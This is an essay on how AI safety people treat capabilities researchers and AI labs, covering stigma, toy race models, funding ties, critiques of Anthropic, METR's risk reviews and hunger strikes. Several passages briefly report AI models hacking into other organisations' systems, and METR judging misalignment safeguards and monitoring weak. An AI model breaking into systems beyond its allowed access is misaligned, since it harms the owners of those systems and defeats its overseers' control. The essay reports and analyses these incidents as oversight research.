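*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) objects to the idea that safety researchers betray their friends by pushing for slower progress. Capabilities researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and the median researcher in a survey put the chance that AI would do so at 5–10%. Grace also argues that capabilities researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone else. If they would retaliate against people who ask for caution, Grace thinks safety researchers should call that a risk of punishment rather than call their own request a "defection".

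Her argument is stronger now than in 2022, because AI executives are themselves asking outsiders to impose restraint, as Axios reported in September 2026.

Stigma can also influence people whom arguments don't reach. Grace points out that many people think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones, but almost nobody wears them in the street because it would be strange. If taking a capabilities job became embarrassing, some people would choose other work without studying the case for AI risk, and the companies would have to pay more to recruit. Stigma would also make safety researchers' beliefs clearer to the public. Anyone who sees them congratulate a friend on joining a pretraining team will reasonably doubt that they think the work could kill everyone.

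Unfortunately, stigma works just as well when the belief behind it is false. Grace notes that a norm can survive even when few people accept the reasons for it, because the rest fear being blamed for not enforcing it. A community that shuns capabilities researchers may therefore find it harder to notice if it has overestimated the danger.

Outsiders can honour people as well as shame them. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked David Robinson for sounding the alarm when he left OpenAI, and said he hoped to write Robinson's name many more times. Thanking people publicly makes leaving less lonely and doesn't require insulting those who stay.

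### Does shame help the careless company?

Grace answers the worry about handing the lead to careless companies with some simple games. In one, two players each have ten units of wealth, and building powerful AI costs one unit. If either builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. If they survive and only one of them built, that player takes the other's ten units. With an invented 30% chance of disaster, a company can expect these gains or losses:

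| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −4 | +3 |
| Company holds back | −10 | 0 |

Shame makes building less attractive. A company will hold back if the shame is worth more than three units when its rival holds back, or more than six when its rival builds. Shaming one company is therefore more likely to work once the others have begun to slow down than while they are racing. Grace herself used a 50% chance of disaster, and at that level a company whose rival holds back has no reason to build even without shame.

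Grace also built a model in which a company should slow down even if its rival never does. The rival works only on capabilities, so a company that works only on safety is certain to lose the race, but the winner gets half the benefit of the company's safety work. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom in this example, but the company still does best by working only on safety, because making the winner's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, but they show that Alexander's conclusion depends on whether Facebook would use what OpenAI's safety researchers had learned.

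### How many capabilities researchers to tolerate

Also in 2022, members of an online forum for effective altruism argued about whether to shun capabilities researchers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and many safety researchers belong to it. One member asked why they kept meeting capabilities researchers at its events. The movement would presumably shun a lobbyist for nuclear weapons makers, and this member thought capabilities work was worse. The opposing argument was that tolerance may be worthwhile if the community produces one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers it tolerates or enables.

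Suppose the world has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, all equally productive. Adding five to the first group and one to the second makes capabilities progress 0.5% faster and safety progress 1% faster. Powerful AI arrives slightly sooner, but the world does about 0.5% more safety research before then. That gain would disappear if the community added ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, which is the ratio the world started with. If some of the five would have taken the same jobs anyway, the gain in safety research is larger.

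This calculation makes tolerance look better than it should because it leaves out the value of the time that governments lose when AI arrives sooner, and the chance that one of the five makes an unusually important discovery. The answer also depends on how many people who take a capabilities job to learn skills later move to safety. The member who wanted stigma doubted that most of them do, and nobody in the argument had a count.

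Others replied that the safety community was far too small to isolate capabilities researchers, and that trying might only turn them against alignment. But people care what their friends think, even if most of the world disagrees. The member who favoured stigma, for example, had become vegan partly because friends they admired were. Another suggestion was to make goodwill conditional on a pledge, such as a promise to move to safety by a certain date, which friends could ask about when the date came. One person had decided to tell capabilities researchers that their work was very harmful while staying cordial.

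Four years later, a participant who had argued for tolerance wrote that the critic had been much closer to the truth. But the participant now thought both had failed to first ask whether anyone could tell the two kinds of research apart clearly enough to know whom to shun. The history of human feedback suggests that this is a serious difficulty, since a rule against people who do "capabilities" would have caught some who thought they were solving alignment. It is easier to stop treating a pretraining job as good news, and to ask anyone who takes one what they hope to achieve.

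### What it costs to condemn a friend

The ties between the companies and the non-profits make even mild disapproval risky. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own money from Coefficient. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, founded the organisation that METR, a model-testing non-profit, grew out of. His wife, Ajeya Cotra, was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient and now works at METR, which has also hired others from Coefficient.

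A researcher at a small non-profit who denounces Anthropic may therefore upset a housemate, an adviser on their next grant and a future manager. That risk can discourage criticism even if nobody makes a threat. Alex Altair, who recently chose researchers for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to choose someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. People who fall out with the network lose that advantage.

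Funders can also have awkward histories with the companies, as Open Philanthropy does with OpenAI, which it gave $30 million in 2017. In 2021 a critic of OpenAI suggested that other AI organisations refuse to hire anyone who still had a non-safety job at OpenAI after January 2022. A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind replied that people with inside experience and a bad impression of the company felt constrained in what they could say and had conflicts of interest.

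*AGI in sight* says that its writers could have said worse things about the companies using only public information. They expected to be punished for it under "niceness norms", and they feared legal trouble because they worked for a possible competitor. *Dear Anthropic people, please don’t release Claude* was posted anonymously, and its author later deleted most of it while still thinking the subject important. One reader disliked the post but wanted a more detailed one, because newcomers tended to trust Anthropic for its links with effective altruism.

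These examples suggest there is pressure not to criticise Anthropic, but the deleted post may just have been bad, and many people who say nothing against Anthropic approve of it. Nobody can count the criticisms that people decided not to write. Critics and funders can still reduce the pressure. A researcher who plans to judge companies can avoid living with their employees, and a funder can promise in writing that criticising a company it has ties with won't affect a grant.

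### Candour, and the case against trusting Anthropic

Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to be frank without being hostile in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022), which he wrote from notes by Nate Soares. He wanted people to discuss disagreements openly instead of hiding them behind "collegial obscurity". The post says OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all doing harm overall and should stop capabilities work, or at least stop publishing it. It also praises OpenAI's charter, its willingness to talk to critics, and its decision to publish an alignment plan. If companies publish their plans, critics can correct the plans and researchers can choose to work for the company with the best one.

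Bensinger and Soares didn't want companies to take this praise as encouragement to keep going. A company can be more careful than its rivals and still be nowhere near careful enough, so a critic can praise a good decision without endorsing the business.

In late November 2025, a writer published a much harsher critique, arguing at length that Anthropic's leaders couldn't be trusted. The writer said that two early investors had left talks with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. The writer also argued that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, might be too weak to restrain the company, and that the directors it chose might be unable to dismiss the chief executive. The easiest charge to check was about the company's scaling policy, whose October 2023 version committed Anthropic to plan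 its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Later versions dropped that commitment, and the writer said that Anthropic hadn't announced the change.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team answered that some of the charges were false and others gave a misleading picture of true events. This employee had contrary private information, which outsiders couldn't check, and had written down what would make them resign. Another reader thought the critique mixed evidence with inference, and wanted its writer to name a standard of conduct and show where Anthropic had fallen short. That reader disclosed that about two-thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares, and that they were friends with people the writer had criticised before.

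The request for a standard was reasonable, since "untrustworthy" could mean anything from changing a plan to lying about it. But much of the discussion then moved to the writer's earlier posts, motives and manners. The writer said they disliked having to publish such things and did it because nobody else had. A newcomer reading this exchange would learn that criticising Anthropic means spending days defending your character. The exchange also showed that insiders will answer a harsh critic in public, so social ties had made criticism harder but had not stopped it.

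The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin got further in October 2026 by listing nine specific things Anthropic had done. One was a new version of its scaling policy, which dropped the promise to slow down or stop alone if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Another was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked into other people's systems. Anthropic later backed away from that letter.

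In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts Amodei's long reply. Amodei defended the new scaling policy but accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including the letter. He listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as making biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models by several months. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. Calvin got an admission, which is more than most critics get, but Amodei didn't promise to restore the old policy.

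### Getting access and publishing a harsh verdict

METR shows that an outsider can work closely with a company and still criticise it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report in March and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that letting its models automate research carried little risk of catastrophe. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed.

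METR published its harshest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If so, this reason for reassurance will no longer hold as the models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

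METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody who had refused to deal with Anthropic could have found this out. This is the best argument for cooperation, and it depended on METR being free to publish an embarrassing conclusion.

Access has limits, however. In another study, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, and that METR said the public version lacked some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk. Readers could not check this material and had to trust METR.

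METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, dealt with secrecy better. It begins by stating that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Outsiders who negotiate access should insist on the right to publish such a statement, and to say when they can't honestly make it.

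Opponents can also easily attack METR for its social ties. In September, Anthropic asked METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, objected that Christiano had once been Amodei's housemate. An old friendship doesn't prove that a review is biased, and METR's critical verdict in October is good evidence that this one wasn't. But a less critical verdict would have been harder to believe. A second reviewer with no friends at the company would help, though few people without such ties know enough to do the work.

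METR has no power to stop a release, and a company can truthfully tell customers that METR agreed the risk was low. Its reviews do the most good if regulators, investors and employees read beyond that conclusion and ask the company to fix the faults METR found.

### The hunger strikes

Three activists tried a much more confrontational approach in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, of the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They chose places where employees would have to walk past them.

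Reichstadter called on Anthropic's leaders and staff to stop developing more powerful AI and to do all they could to end the race. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. DeepMind told reporters that safety was a priority, but didn't make the promise. Anthropic made no public concession. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, Sheremet after about two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month.

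In January 2026 Hassabis said in an interview at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but the strike probably doesn't deserve much of the credit, because Hassabis had held a similar view for years. Alexander's 2022 post quotes him as saying that it might be best to pause as superintelligence approached. The strikes did get the idea of a conditional pause into the news, but they harmed three people's health.

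Protest at an office door can also frighten the people it is meant to persuade. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. The hunger strikers had threatened nobody, but employees who feel unsafe may not distinguish one protester from another. Activists who want to reach staff should tell the company their plans in advance, leave room for people to get past, and never go to anyone's home.

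### Do moderates gain from radicals?

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates. Herbert Haines, in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose sharply in the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent. He concluded that donors were partly trying to strengthen the moderates as an alternative to the militants.

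Experiments partly support this idea. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when a radical one used disruptive tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. So people who call for a global ban on superintelligence without using disruptive tactics may do little to make METR look moderate.

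Ostarek and colleagues found a small effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group unexposed to the protests, so other news that week may have contributed to the rise.

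The radicals themselves often become less popular. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protests made observers identify less with the protesters and support their movement less. Violence is even riskier. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) estimates that violent protests after Martin Luther King's assassination moved white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 presidential election, perhaps enough to decide it.

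These studies mostly measure the reactions of donors, voters or the general public, while METR needs the trust of a few companies. Managers at those companies might prefer dealing with METR to dealing with hunger strikers, or they might decide that everyone worried about extinction is a potential nuisance. Results about blocked roads also may not apply to hunger strikes, which mainly hurt the striker.

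A violent radical could probably hurt a group like METR more than a peaceful one could help it. The group can protect itself by keeping its staff and money separate from protest groups and by condemning threats immediately. It doesn't have to disown a demand just because protesters share it. If a peaceful protest gets a company's attention, a moderate group can then ask for something the company could grant that month, such as permission to publish what a reviewer found.
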